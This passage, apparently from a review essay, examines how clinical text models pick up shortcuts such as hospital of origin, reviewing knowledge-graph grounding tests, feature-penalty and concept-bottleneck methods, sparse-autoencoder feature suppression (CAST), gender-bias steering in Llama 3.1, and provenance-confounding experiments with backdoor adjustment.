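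A link also doesn't show the direction of an effect. A graph that connects asthma to pneumonia would seem to support a model that raises an asthmatic's predicted risk just as much as one that lowers it.

### Shuffling the graph

If a model reasons from the relations in a graph, false relations should make it perform worse. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this outside medicine in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained question-answering models with a graph of everyday facts, then altered every edge in the graph and tested the models again without retraining them. Some alterations changed the relation between two concepts, and others rewired an edge to an unrelated concept. In medicine, rewiring could turn "pneumonia, site, lung" into "pneumonia, site, kidney".

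On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one model scored 62.0% without a graph and 68.0% with it. It still scored 67.6% after the researchers deleted all but ten edges, and 66.4% after they replaced its entire numerical summary of the graph with zeros, so most of the improvement did not depend on anything in the graph. But on CommonsenseQA, rewiring the edges eliminated the whole gain. Raman and colleagues also trained a program to look for changes to the graph that seemed harmful but would not hurt the model, and with those changes the model kept more than half the gain.

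They also asked people to rate the paths the model had weighted most heavily on questions it answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths from the original graph scored about 0.1 for usefulness. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a prediction by reading its path.

Researchers have since run similar tests on medical graphs. Zeng and colleagues retrained two systems, QA-GNN and GreaseLM, on medical licensing questions, using several versions of UMLS and then an almost empty graph. *KAT-GNN* (2025), a study of risk prediction from hospital records, compared edges from medical vocabularies with an equal number of random edges. *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) shuffled a graph used to predict how drugs change gene activity.

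| Test | Real graph | Altered graph | No graph, or nearly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues, OpenBookQA, accuracy | 68.0% | 67.0% (rewired) | 62.0% |
| Raman and colleagues, CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 57.2% | 52.2% (rewired) | 53.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues, QA-GNN, accuracy | 37.5–38.7% | – | 37.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues, GreaseLM, accuracy | 37.7–39.3% | – | 36.7% |
| *KAT-GNN*, diagnoses, AUROC | 0.765 | 0.759 (random edges) | – |
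| *KAT-GNN*, laboratory tests, AUROC | 0.924 | 0.923 (random edges) | – |
| *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling*, correlation | 0.708 | 0.537 (shuffled) | – |

A medical graph made almost no difference to QA-GNN. GreaseLM did somewhat better with one, but the version of UMLS hardly mattered. In KAT-GNN, the advantage of real edges over random ones was statistically significant for diagnoses but only about half a point of AUROC. These results don't prove that the models ignore medical knowledge, because a shuffled graph still contains the right concepts, and a model may use those regardless of how they are connected.

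A test on tables of medical data supports that reading. In *Cross-Domain Feature Expansion for Tabular Medical Data via Knowledge Graphs Injection* (2026), deleting half the edges in the knowledge graph barely changed MedKGTab's error, but deleting a fifth of the concepts raised it by about 14%. Information about which words name the same disease seems to help these models more than information about what the disease causes.

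### Missing links and unreliable codes

Before a model can use a knowledge base, a program has to match words in the text to concepts, and this often goes wrong. Zeng and colleagues manually checked all 219 matches that two common programs made for 40 exam answers. Only 47% of one program's matches were correct, and 36% of the other's. The rest were wrong or too general to be informative. Hospital notes, with their abbreviations and typing errors, are probably harder to match.

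Sometimes the program finds no concept to link to, as happened with 59% of the answer options in QA-GNN's medical test. Zeng and colleagues read the code of such systems and found that it filled the gap with a fixed concept, using serine, an amino acid, if the question had no link and ethanol if the answer had none. Any path a doctor traced in those cases would start or end at a substance unrelated to the question.

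Traceability also requires knowing which release of the knowledge base a model used. Of the 25 studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, 21 did not name the UMLS release. Curated graphs may cover rare diseases and little-studied patient groups poorly, and no release from 2019 could have included Covid-19.

Another weakness of diagnosis codes is that hospitals assign many of them for billing, so a code reflects local practice as well as the patient's condition. In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024) compared codes with laboratory results for seven conditions that a laboratory test can establish, including anemia and high potassium. They used records from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and from Stanford's children's and adult hospitals in California.

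The two children's hospitals had patients of similar ages and moderately different test results, but their codes differed much more. For all seven conditions, the odds that an admission carried the relevant code were higher at Stanford, from 2.2 times as high for a shortage of certain white blood cells to 18.4 times as high for high potassium. In Toronto, tests showed severely high potassium in 810 admissions, but only 38 admissions had a code for high potassium of any degree. At Stanford, the figures were 588 and 353.

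Across the three groups of patients, the codes identified an average of only 20% of the cases that the tests revealed, and they seldom appeared when the test was normal. A classifier trained at Stanford might therefore learn to treat a missing code for high potassium as reassuring, which would be dangerous in Toronto. The code fails the stability condition even though high potassium matters in any hospital.

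Guo and colleagues note that Canadian and American coding practices differ and that the hospitals process their data differently, which may explain part of the gap. Test results are also not perfectly comparable, because SickKids ordered fewer tests and the hospitals set different limits for a normal result. The same platelet count could be normal in one hospital and abnormal in the other. A model that receives the number itself avoids the problem of differing limits, provided the units match.

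### Replies and controls

Defenders of grounding can answer some of these objections well. Shuffling the graph made predictions much worse in the drug study, where the graph supplied biological relations that the model apparently couldn't learn from its other data. *HypKG* (2025) reports that its model predicted better on two sets of patient records than a version whose medical concepts started from random numbers. Outside knowledge may also matter most when there are few patients to learn from. GraphCare predicted length of stay about as accurately from 36 patients' records as the best competing model did from about 720, which should interest small hospitals that struggle to train their own models.

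Supporters of knowledge bases can also blame weak results on poor engineering. Zeng and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Maybe not", because they think nobody has yet tested UMLS under conditions that would reveal its contribution. Switching to a different linking program cut the share of unlinked answers from 59% to about 1%, although that program also made more wrong links. A system can also link to test results and the text of the note instead of billing codes.

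These replies make grounding worth pursuing, but studies still need the missing controls. A study needs to compare its model with the same model trained on the same text, for just as long, without the knowledge base. UmlsBERT lacked that comparison. For a system like DR.KNOWS, a useful control would supply paths of the same length from another patient's note. If the diagnoses improved just as much, the improvement would come from the longer prompt rather than the medical content.

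The shuffle should change which concepts are connected without changing how many connections each one has. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) describes a version that does this by swapping the endpoints of randomly chosen edges. Otherwise, a model might do worse merely because well-connected concepts, which tend to be common, had lost connections. Researchers should shuffle the graph under a frozen model to test whether that model uses the relations, and also retrain on the shuffled graph to test whether it needed them.

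If a system chooses when to consult a knowledge base, its choices need to be tested against a control. The system in *Import What You Need* (2026) learned to skip outside knowledge in 31% of hospital visits. To check that it was choosing well, the researchers kept that percentage fixed and shuffled which visits received the knowledge.

A model could pass all these tests and still use a shortcut, because a knowledge graph adds information without removing any. The hospital's name is still in the note, and a late entry about hospice care, which can reveal the outcome, links to a valid medical concept.

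## The case for controlling which features a model uses

Supporters of feature constraints want to stop a model from using the hospital's name rather than hope that medical knowledge will outweigh it. Their main argument is that many models usually fit the same notes about equally well, and one may rely on kidney function while another relies partly on ward names. If their test scores are the same, the scores can't show which model is valid, so somebody has to specify which features a valid model may use.

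### Models that tie on the test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows how differently such models can behave. The researchers trained 15 versions of a system that predicts acute kidney injury from coded hospital records. They used the same data each time and varied only the random starting values and the type of network unit. All 15 versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

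The researchers then shifted every entry in the test records to a different time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on kidney injury. Doctors usually measure creatinine in the morning with other routine tests, and order it at other hours for patients who need closer watching, so the timing of a test hints at how worried the staff are. After these changes, the models' scores fell and varied more. Of two versions that differed only in their random seed, one changed its predictions far more than the other. Timing is partly a valid signal, since kidney function varies over the day, but a version trained without timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test set.

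Language models vary in the same way. The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured the correlation between each version's similarity scores and the share of women in an occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was largely unrelated to the versions' accuracy.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the set of roughly equally accurate models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can read. The supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is therefore often a myth, in her view. She counts models constrained to obey medical knowledge as interpretable, such as those with a rule that predicted risk may only rise as a certain variable rises. Such a rule would have kept asthma from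 lowering the predicted risk of death in the pneumonia project.

Rudin's "probably" is an important qualification, because a large set of accurate models need not include a valid one, and her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful variables, not free text. If a shortcut predicts the outcome better than any valid feature in the note, forbidding it will lower the score at the training hospital. *Underspecification* claims only that constraints should not lower the score when the sole problem is that several models score equally well. In other cases, supporters of constraints have to accept a lower score and argue that the old one was inflated.

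### Penalties on forbidden inputs

Researchers can apply a constraint to the text itself, for instance by masking words about discharge or rewriting notes in other styles. They can also leave the text alone and change the training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty whenever a model's output is sensitive to an input that an expert has marked as irrelevant. Training then minimizes

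L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual one and rewards correct answers. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of that class. In the middle term, Aₙ_d is 1 if the expert marked input d as irrelevant for example n and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a slight change in that input would change the log probabilities. The last term keeps the model's weights θ small.

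Suppose a simple model takes the ward's name as one input with a weight of 2 and predicts a 10% risk of death. The derivative is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 1.6, so the penalty is 2.56 before multiplying by λ₁. If training halves the weight and the prediction stays at 10%, the penalty falls to 0.64. Unmarked inputs incur no penalty.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They added a small gray square to each image, whose shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% accurate on the test. A network trained with the penalty on the gray squares reached about 96% on the test, matching a network trained on the original images. In a simpler test, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to change which of two rules the network learned, as long as every training batch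 included marked examples.

Ross and colleagues chose to penalize inputs rather than delete them because experts make mistakes, and a penalized input can still contribute if it improves the predictions enough. The usual way to set the penalty's weight, λ₁, is to pick the value with the best validation score, but this fails when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size.

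The method is harder to use on clinical notes. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that have no individual meaning, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that experts may struggle to mark such inputs. The derivative also measures only the effect of small changes, and replacing "Mercy" with another hospital's name is a large change. Even if the penalty completely stopped a model from using the name, the model could still recognize Mercy from the hospital's note templates.

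When nobody knows which inputs to mark, the same paper suggests training a model, then training another with a penalty for using the inputs the first relied on most. An expert can then choose among several accurate models that work in different ways. This method produced a model that relied on the digits without any marking, but on a set of newsgroup posts, the only text tested, test accuracy was unstable from one model to the next.

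### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a stricter approach, in which a network first predicts a set of concepts chosen by people and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. A doctor can correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the outcome prediction changes. In the paper's tests, these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and guiding them to use the right concepts could make them more robust when the data changed.

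In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built such models from clinical notes with a system called HACHI. A language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the patient and answers them for every note. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the answers. The system replaces questions until the AUROC stops improving. Clinicians and data scientists then review the result and change the instructions for the next round.

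One of their models predicts which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury. The first version used five questions and reached an AUROC of 0.92, but the team found faults in two of the questions. One was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness. Whether staff mention it depends on how they write notes as well as on the child's condition. The other was about a "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn about only from a scan. Many of the children had already been scanned and diagnosed at other hospitals before they arrived.

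The team removed those children and required every question to be about the patient. The AUROC fell to 0.90, which they expected because the first AUROC had been inflated. But now a normal coma score raised the predicted risk, so they required each weight to have the direction that the language model had labeled medically plausible. This corrected the weights without lowering the AUROC.

The third model still had a much higher AUROC at the Oakland campus (0.93) than at Mission Bay (0.71). Oakland had supplied three-quarters of the patients, and loss of consciousness, the strongest predictor there, was less informative at Mission Bay. Giving the two campuses equal weight raised Mission Bay's AUROC to 0.80 and left Oakland's unchanged. The overall AUROC was 0.91.

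This is a good argument for models that people can read, because a team that looked only at the overall AUROC would have kept the first version, which was the worst of the four. It is also an argument for testing by hospital, because reading the five questions did not reveal the problem at Mission Bay. Documentation still affects the final model's predictions. A normal gait lowers the predicted risk, so a child whose nurse did not record her gait will look slightly sicker than one whose nurse recorded a normal gait.

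Concept bottlenecks can also fail without anyone noticing. If a concept is a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, the decimals can carry other information. The network might give "kidney failure" a score of 0.91 at Mercy and 0.88 elsewhere for equally sick patients, and the final layer could use the difference. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two remedies: training the two stages separately and using strict yes-or-no concepts. HACHI does both. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a more basic problem, which is that the concepts it examined did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

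A concept can also be too close to the label. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) warn that even standard clinical variables can act as shortcuts if they partly define the diagnosis, in this case acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. To reduce this risk, they used a language model to extract more concepts from notes and scan reports, and performance rose by 8% to 10%.

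They argue that the notes are less prone to the problem because doctors wrote them independently of the labels. However, the clinician labeled the patients by reading notes and scan reports, and one of the new concepts was the language model's overall assessment of whether the patient had the syndrome. Some of the gain may come from the clinician and the model reaching the same conclusion from the same text.

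Reducing a note to a handful of concepts also discards much of what it contains. *ShifaMind* (2026), which assigns ICD-10 codes, tries to keep more of that information by using the encoder's full output to adjust how much each concept counts. According to the paper, earlier attempts to widen the bottleneck made the concepts harder to inspect.

### Subtracting features inside the model

Mu and Chen's method, CAST, looks for features that an encoder has already learned, labels them, and removes the unwanted ones while the rest of the model trains, so no one has to choose concepts in advance. Mu and Chen used it to predict death within 30 days of discharge on the benchmark of 49,832 MIMIC-IV notes. Their main encoder was the ClinicalBERT that UmlsBERT started from, not Huang and colleagues' model of the same name.

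The first step is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the encoder's internal activity with a few active features at a time. For each token t, the encoder produces a list of numbers hₜ at a chosen layer. The autoencoder converts hₜ into 8,192 feature strengths, of which only 64 may be active, and then rebuilds hₜ from them. Mu and Chen trained it on 200,000 MIMIC notes to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something specific, such as a diagnosis or a line break.

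Next, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, labels the features. It is given the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, describes what they have in common, assigns the feature to one of seven categories, and classifies the feature as related to mortality or not. It also suggests medical search terms. A program looks these up in ICD-10, and the language model can choose codes only from the results, so it cannot invent one. In layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, near the top of the network, 58% of the features received a code.

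Mu and Chen ran the labeling three times. They suppressed a feature only if the language model classified it in all three runs as an artifact of formatting or of de-identification (the removal of names and dates from the database) and as unrelated to mortality. About half of the features labeled as artifacts in at least one run met this standard. The rule guards against random errors, but not against mistakes the model makes every time.

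CAST then subtracts the suppressed features from the encoder's activity:

h̃ₜ = hₜ − Σⱼ zₜⱼ wⱼ

The sum runs over the suppressed features, zₜⱼ is the strength of feature j at token t, and wⱼ is the pattern that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activity. If the line-break feature has a strength of 3 at some token, CAST subtracts three times its pattern there. The later layers learn to predict death from what remains. Because CAST subtracts from the original hₜ instead of using the rebuilt version, it keeps any clinical information that the autoencoder failed to capture. It also keeps any shortcuts that the autoencoder missed, and other features may still carry information about a suppressed feature.

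Finally, CAST estimates how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction:

aⱼ = Σₜ zₜⱼ ⟨∇ₜs, wⱼ⟩

Here s is the model's score for death before it is converted into a probability, and ∇ₜs is the direction in which a small change at token t would raise that score most. The angle brackets measure how far the feature's pattern points in that direction. A positive aⱼ means the feature raised the predicted risk. Mu and Chen checked this shortcut calculation on 30 notes by removing features one at a time. The two methods ranked the features almost identically (a correlation of 0.976), although the estimated effect sizes were off by 38% on average.

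### How much CAST improved predictions

With ClinicalBERT and layer 11, CAST raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the visible artifacts from the notes before ordinary fine-tuning raised it almost as much, to 0.855, without an autoencoder. But deletion did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when Mu and Chen repeated the comparison at layer 8, and its AUROC was clearly worse with Clinical-Longformer, an encoder that reads longer passages.

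To test whether blocking any set of features would help, Mu and Chen also blocked equal numbers of artifact features and mortality-related features in separate models. Blocking the artifacts improved performance and blocking the mortality-related features reduced it, so the labels must capture a real difference between the two groups of features. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of features matters.

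The gains varied with the encoder, the layer and the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders are the kind described above, and Matryoshka autoencoders nest small sets of features inside larger ones. Mu and Chen resampled the test patients 10,000 times to judge whether a gain could be luck. The p-value is roughly the share of resamples in which CAST did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

| Encoder and layer | Autoencoder | AUROC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUROC, CAST | p-value |
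|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | TopK | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.0002 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | Matryoshka | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.23 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | TopK | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.01 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | Matryoshka | 0.825 | 0.842 | 0.03 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | TopK | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.009 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | Matryoshka | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.998 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | TopK | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.69 |
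| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | Matryoshka | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.61 |

AUROC improved significantly in four of the eight comparisons. F1 improved significantly in five at the standard threshold of 0.5, but in none when each model used its best threshold on validation data. Much of the gain in F1 therefore seems to depend on where the threshold is set. Resampling patients also doesn't account for random variation in training, and every reported run used the same random seed. The kidney-injury experiment suggests that another seed could produce a noticeably different model.

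CAST improved the Brier score in seven of the eight comparisons, but the scores were very poor to begin with. In the main ClinicalBERT test, the score fell from 0.091 to 0.088. About 3.6% of the test patients died, so giving every patient a 3.6% risk would score 0.035. The scores are probably poor because Mu and Chen weighted deaths heavily in training, which inflates predicted risks. A hospital would have to recalibrate the model before using its probabilities.

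Mu and Chen also ran the finished models on 42,548 older notes from MIMIC-III. The main ClinicalBERT model again had a higher AUROC with CAST than with ordinary fine-tuning (0.842 against 0.826), but its F1 and Brier score were slightly worse. The notes come from a different period and an older record system, but from the same Boston hospital, and more than half of the autoencoder's training notes were from MIMIC-III. Mu and Chen say that this does not test how the model performs in a different setting, and they recommend testing at other institutions.

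They do not report whether the prediction stays the same when someone changes a heading or template in a note, which is the test that supporters of feature constraints would count as proof. Their main evidence is a better score on notes from the same hospital, but this approach began from the observation that such scores can't distinguish valid models from invalid ones.

### Reading CAST's audit trail

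Mu and Chen present the list of features behind each prediction as an audit trail that clinicians could review. Many entries make sense. For example, palliative care, metastatic cancer and acute kidney failure raise the predicted risk of death, and being able to walk independently lowers it.

Other entries look less convincing next to the text that activates them. The paper's main table lists feature 6730 as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, with the ICD-10 code J44.1. The appendix describes the same feature as worsening or new symptoms in general, and its sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, "worsening pain" and drainage. The passage reads like standard instructions on when to call the doctor after an operation. The appendix also gives the feature a second code, G70.01, for a flare-up of a muscle disease. The language model seems to have matched the word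 "exacerbation" to the codes for two unrelated illnesses.

A clinician who saw only the main label might think the model had detected lung disease in a patient whose lungs were fine. Restricting the language model to real codes stopped it from inventing codes, but didn't ensure that the codes were right.

Feature 4415 responds to a "soft" abdomen in phrases that record a normal examination. It raises the predicted risk more than palliative care does (0.21 against 0.18), but it is missing from the main table of top features. A soft abdomen is reassuring, so the feature may be responding to something else, such as the kind of patient whose abdomen doctors examine and describe in a set phrase. Its ICD-10 code, R19.1, is for abnormal bowel sounds, although the feature's description mentions normal ones.

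Another feature, which lowers the risk, is labeled "presence or absence of major surgical or invasive procedures". Its sample passage is only "major surgical or invasive procedure" followed by a colon, which looks like a section heading. If so, the filter has let through a documentation cue with a clinical label.

These features remained because CAST suppresses only formatting and de-identification artifacts, such as line breaks, semicolons, and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC. Suppressing the placeholders is sensible, but a live hospital's notes wouldn't contain them. In the invented discharge note, the language model would probably label "GOALS OF CARE: discussed" and the late hospice entry as related to mortality, and CAST wouldn't suppress either. CAST might also not suppress "Ward 7 West", because it is neither formatting nor a placeholder.

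Supporters can fairly answer that nobody could have raised these objections about an ordinary fine-tuned encoder, because it has no list of features to inspect. Someone who distrusts the "soft" abdomen feature can suppress it and retrain the model. But this requires experts to read the passages as well as the labels, and Mu and Chen acknowledge that no clinicians have yet validated the labels.

### Correcting answers without naming the shortcut

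All these methods require a person or a language model to identify the unwanted features. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, try to avoid this step. They first measured how often a patient's stated gender affects a diagnosis when it shouldn't. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, discharge summaries and asked whether each patient had a given disease. They asked every question twice, once with a sentence in the prompt saying the patient was male and once with a sentence saying the patient was female.

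The answer changed in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for hypertension, with the other 14 diseases in between. Since the summary was identical both times, this is direct evidence that the model used the gender word. These rates may somewhat overstate the problem in practice, because the researchers changed only the prompt. If a summary says "he" throughout, one of the two prompts contradicts it, which would rarely happen with real prompts.

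Their correction follows how the model's preference develops from layer to layer. At each layer ℓ, they apply the model's own output step early, as if that layer were the last, and calculate the margin m_ℓ, the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". They compare the margin at an early layer, mₑ, where the model first seems to commit to an answer, with the margin at the final layer, m_f. The rule sets a correction e as follows:

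- If the two margins have opposite signs, e = 0, and the answer stays as it is.
- If they agree and the margin has grown by more than a threshold τ, so that |m_f| − |mₑ| > τ, then e = mₑ. This pushes the answer further in the direction the model already favored.
- If they agree but the margin has not grown by that much, e = −mₑ when the early preference was "Yes", which pushes toward "No". When it was "No", e = 0.

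The model then generates its answer with αe added to the score for "Yes" and subtracted from the score for "No", so the margin moves by 2αe. With the paper's settings (α = 0.5 and τ = 0.5), if the early margin is 1.0 and the final margin is 2.0, the margin shifts by 1.0 toward "Yes". If the final margin were only 1.2, it would shift by 1.0 toward "No".

Sakib and colleagues explain that reinforcing a preference can fix an error because, in most errors of this kind, the layers favored the right answer but the model generated a different one. The prompt also allowed the answer "Questionable", so in some of the fixes, reinforcement may have turned that answer into a definite one.

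Across the 16 diseases, the method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because the model had far more correct answers than errors, the published rates imply roughly 400 corrections and 200 new errors. The method still did much better than the alternatives. Telling the model to rely strictly on documented clinical findings did more harm than good, and asking it to reason step by step made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong.

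The corrections seemed to target errors caused by gender. They fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the stated gender changed, compared with 4.9% of those that did not. To check whether the first kind was simply easier to fix, the researchers pushed every error toward the right answer by the same amount, and the two kinds responded almost equally. The method also helped with the drug-use task from their earlier work, where the share of answers that changed when they deleted mentions of alcohol and smoking fell from 31.7% to 16.8%.

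But the method reduces reliance on a shortcut without eliminating it. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, and for diabetes from 35.1% to 21.5%. The share rose for high triglycerides and venous insufficiency, where the method also introduced more errors than it corrected. The best strength also varies by task. On the drug-use notes, the setting that worked best for the 16 diseases made results slightly worse overall, so a hospital would need some correctly labeled notes to choose the strength.

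Across all 16 diseases, the correction alone reduced the share of answers that changed with gender from 25.1% to 21.5%. Rewording the prompt alone, with the same task and answer options, had about the same effect (21.2%). Combining the two reduced the share to 16.1%, so about one answer in six still depended on the stated gender.

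## Whether testing elsewhere exposes reliance on the hospital of origin

Supporters of external validation expect a model that recognizes one hospital's notes to do worse at another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested chest X-ray models across three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, and similarly argue that tests on data from varied hospitals can reveal reliance on the hospital of origin.

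DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, agree that failure at a new hospital is a warning, but they think good performance there proves little. Their X-ray models lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals, and they concluded that some of the remaining half also came from shortcuts that happened to work at both the original and new hospitals.

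### How the source of a note becomes a prediction

Confounding by provenance occurs only if notes from different sources are written differently enough for a model to tell the sources apart, and the label is more common in one source than in another. Researchers can easily create both conditions by pooling notes.

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* gives an example from SHAC, a collection of social histories that medical students labeled for drug use and other risk factors. Of 2,528 histories from the University of Washington, 41.1% recorded current or past drug use, compared with 19.8% of 1,877 from MIMIC. The Washington patients had chronic pain and the MIMIC patients had been in intensive care. The team that built SHAC had also chosen many histories likely to mention risk factors. The gap therefore probably reflects how people selected the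 notes rather than how common drug use was at either hospital.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe what a model can do with text that has no bearing on the label. For a set of hospitals z, the prediction is

P(label | irrelevant text) = Σ_z P(label | hospital z) × P(hospital z | irrelevant text)

A prediction based on the hospital of origin depends on how common the label is at each hospital and how confidently the text identifies the hospital. Suppose 40% of notes at hospital A and 10% at hospital B have the label, and headings and abbreviations identify the hospital with 90% certainty. Without using any clinical content, a model would predict 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37 for a note that looks like A's and 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.13 for one that looks like B's.

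In a test with 1,000 notes from each hospital, these predictions are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.66. If the prevalence at A then falls to 10%, perhaps because the hospital starts screening everyone instead of only high-risk patients, the model still gives A's notes a probability of 0.37. It predicts 500 positive notes when there are 200, and its AUROC drops to 0.50.

The model failed at the same hospitals when only the link between hospital and label changed. Its AUROC within each hospital was 0.50 from the start, so the 0.66 came entirely from ranking hospital A's notes above hospital B's.

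### Changing the link on purpose

*Backdoor Adjustment* bases its experiment on this idea. It trained simple classifiers on 2,000 SHAC histories, with drug use in 50% of the Washington histories and 20% of the MIMIC ones. It then drew test sets of 500 histories in which the ratio between the two rates varied widely, while the overall rate of drug use and the share of notes from each source matched the training data. The experiment covered 1,287 combinations of settings.

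The measure of performance was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. The ordinary classifiers got worse as drug use became more common in the MIMIC test histories relative to Washington's. The AUPRC of a classifier that recorded only which words were present ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 across the settings.

Larger language models do not remove the problem. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, repeated the test with text representations from Llama 2, an open model. They measured the slope of AUPRC against the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates, where a slope of zero means the shift has no effect. In one setting, the slope was 0.012 for Llama 2 and 0.016 for the word-presence classifier, a negligible advantage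 for Llama 2. Llama 2 was clearly steadier than Sentence-BERT, a smaller encoder.

Tan and colleagues put such tests into a software toolkit. They fine-tuned BERT on notes from two sources, with about 80% of notes positive in one source and 20% in the other, then tested it on notes with these rates reversed. Half of all notes came from each source, and half were positive.

Three of their six datasets combine text from distinct sources, and two of these are clinical. One is SHAC, and the other uses MIMIC notes from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict death in hospital. The latter treats the route of admission (emergency room or referral) as the source, which is debatable because arriving as an emergency does bear on a patient's risk of dying. The third dataset combines hate speech from two sources. The remaining three replace the source with another attribute, such as the patient's sex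 in another set of MIMIC notes.

The main measure was worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group of notes where it does worst. Under the reversed ratio, models trained in the ordinary way scored 0.83 on drug use but only 0.37 on death. A likely reason is that a social history usually states whether the patient uses drugs, whereas early notes contain only weak signs of who will die, so the source of the note has more influence on predictions of death.

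Tan and colleagues also looked for a moment in training when the model had learned the task but not the shortcut, and found none. Among five versions trained from different random seeds, the score on familiar data did not predict the score after the reversal. The size of the shift predicted performance much better, and a linear fit between it and worst-group accuracy explained 86% to 97% of the variation in the three datasets with distinct sources.

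### Breaking the link in training

Backdoor adjustment tries to remove the source's influence from the prediction. The model receives the hospital as an extra input in training, so it has less reason to infer the hospital from the wording. At prediction time, it scores each note as if it came from every hospital in turn and averages the results:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Here x is the note, y is the label and P(z) is hospital z's share of the training notes. This formula fixes the weight on each hospital, whereas in the decomposition above the weight depended on how much the note looked like that hospital's. If A and B supplied equal numbers of notes, a note with no clinical content gets a predicted probability of 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25, whatever its headings look like. After A's prevalence falls to 10%, 0.25 is too high, so the model needs recalibration, but it no longer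 ranks A's patients above B's without a clinical reason.

On SHAC, the adjustment narrowed the word-presence classifier's AUPRC range to between 0.90 and 0.94. With Sentence-BERT, it raised AUPRC by 0.04 to 0.06 at the far end of the shift. When the test set exaggerated the training pattern, with even more of the drug use in Washington's notes, the adjusted models scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower than ordinary ones. This is expected because the shortcut works better in that direction and the adjusted models no longer use it.

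The toolkit implements nineteen training methods, but Tan and colleagues left backdoor adjustment out of the main comparison because it was not designed for fine-tuning a whole language model. In a side test on SHAC, backdoor adjustment scored 0.52, compared with 0.83 for ordinary training. They still suggest it for models that turn out to be sensitive to the source, but that result makes the suggestion seem hard to justify for fine-tuned encoders.

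The other eighteen include ordinary training and two simple forms of resampling. Upsampling repeats notes from under-represented combinations of source and label, and downsampling discards notes from over-represented ones, until the label is equally common in every source. Most of the rest are more elaborate. DANN, for example, trains a second network to predict the source from the encoder's output, and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. LISA blends pairs of examples that match in label or source but not both.

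The table shows results after the reversal. "Pooled" AUPRC ranks all patients together, and "by source" averages the AUPRC within each source.

| Training method | Drug use, worst-group accuracy | Death, worst-group accuracy | Death, pooled AUPRC | Death, AUPRC by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
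| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| DANN | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

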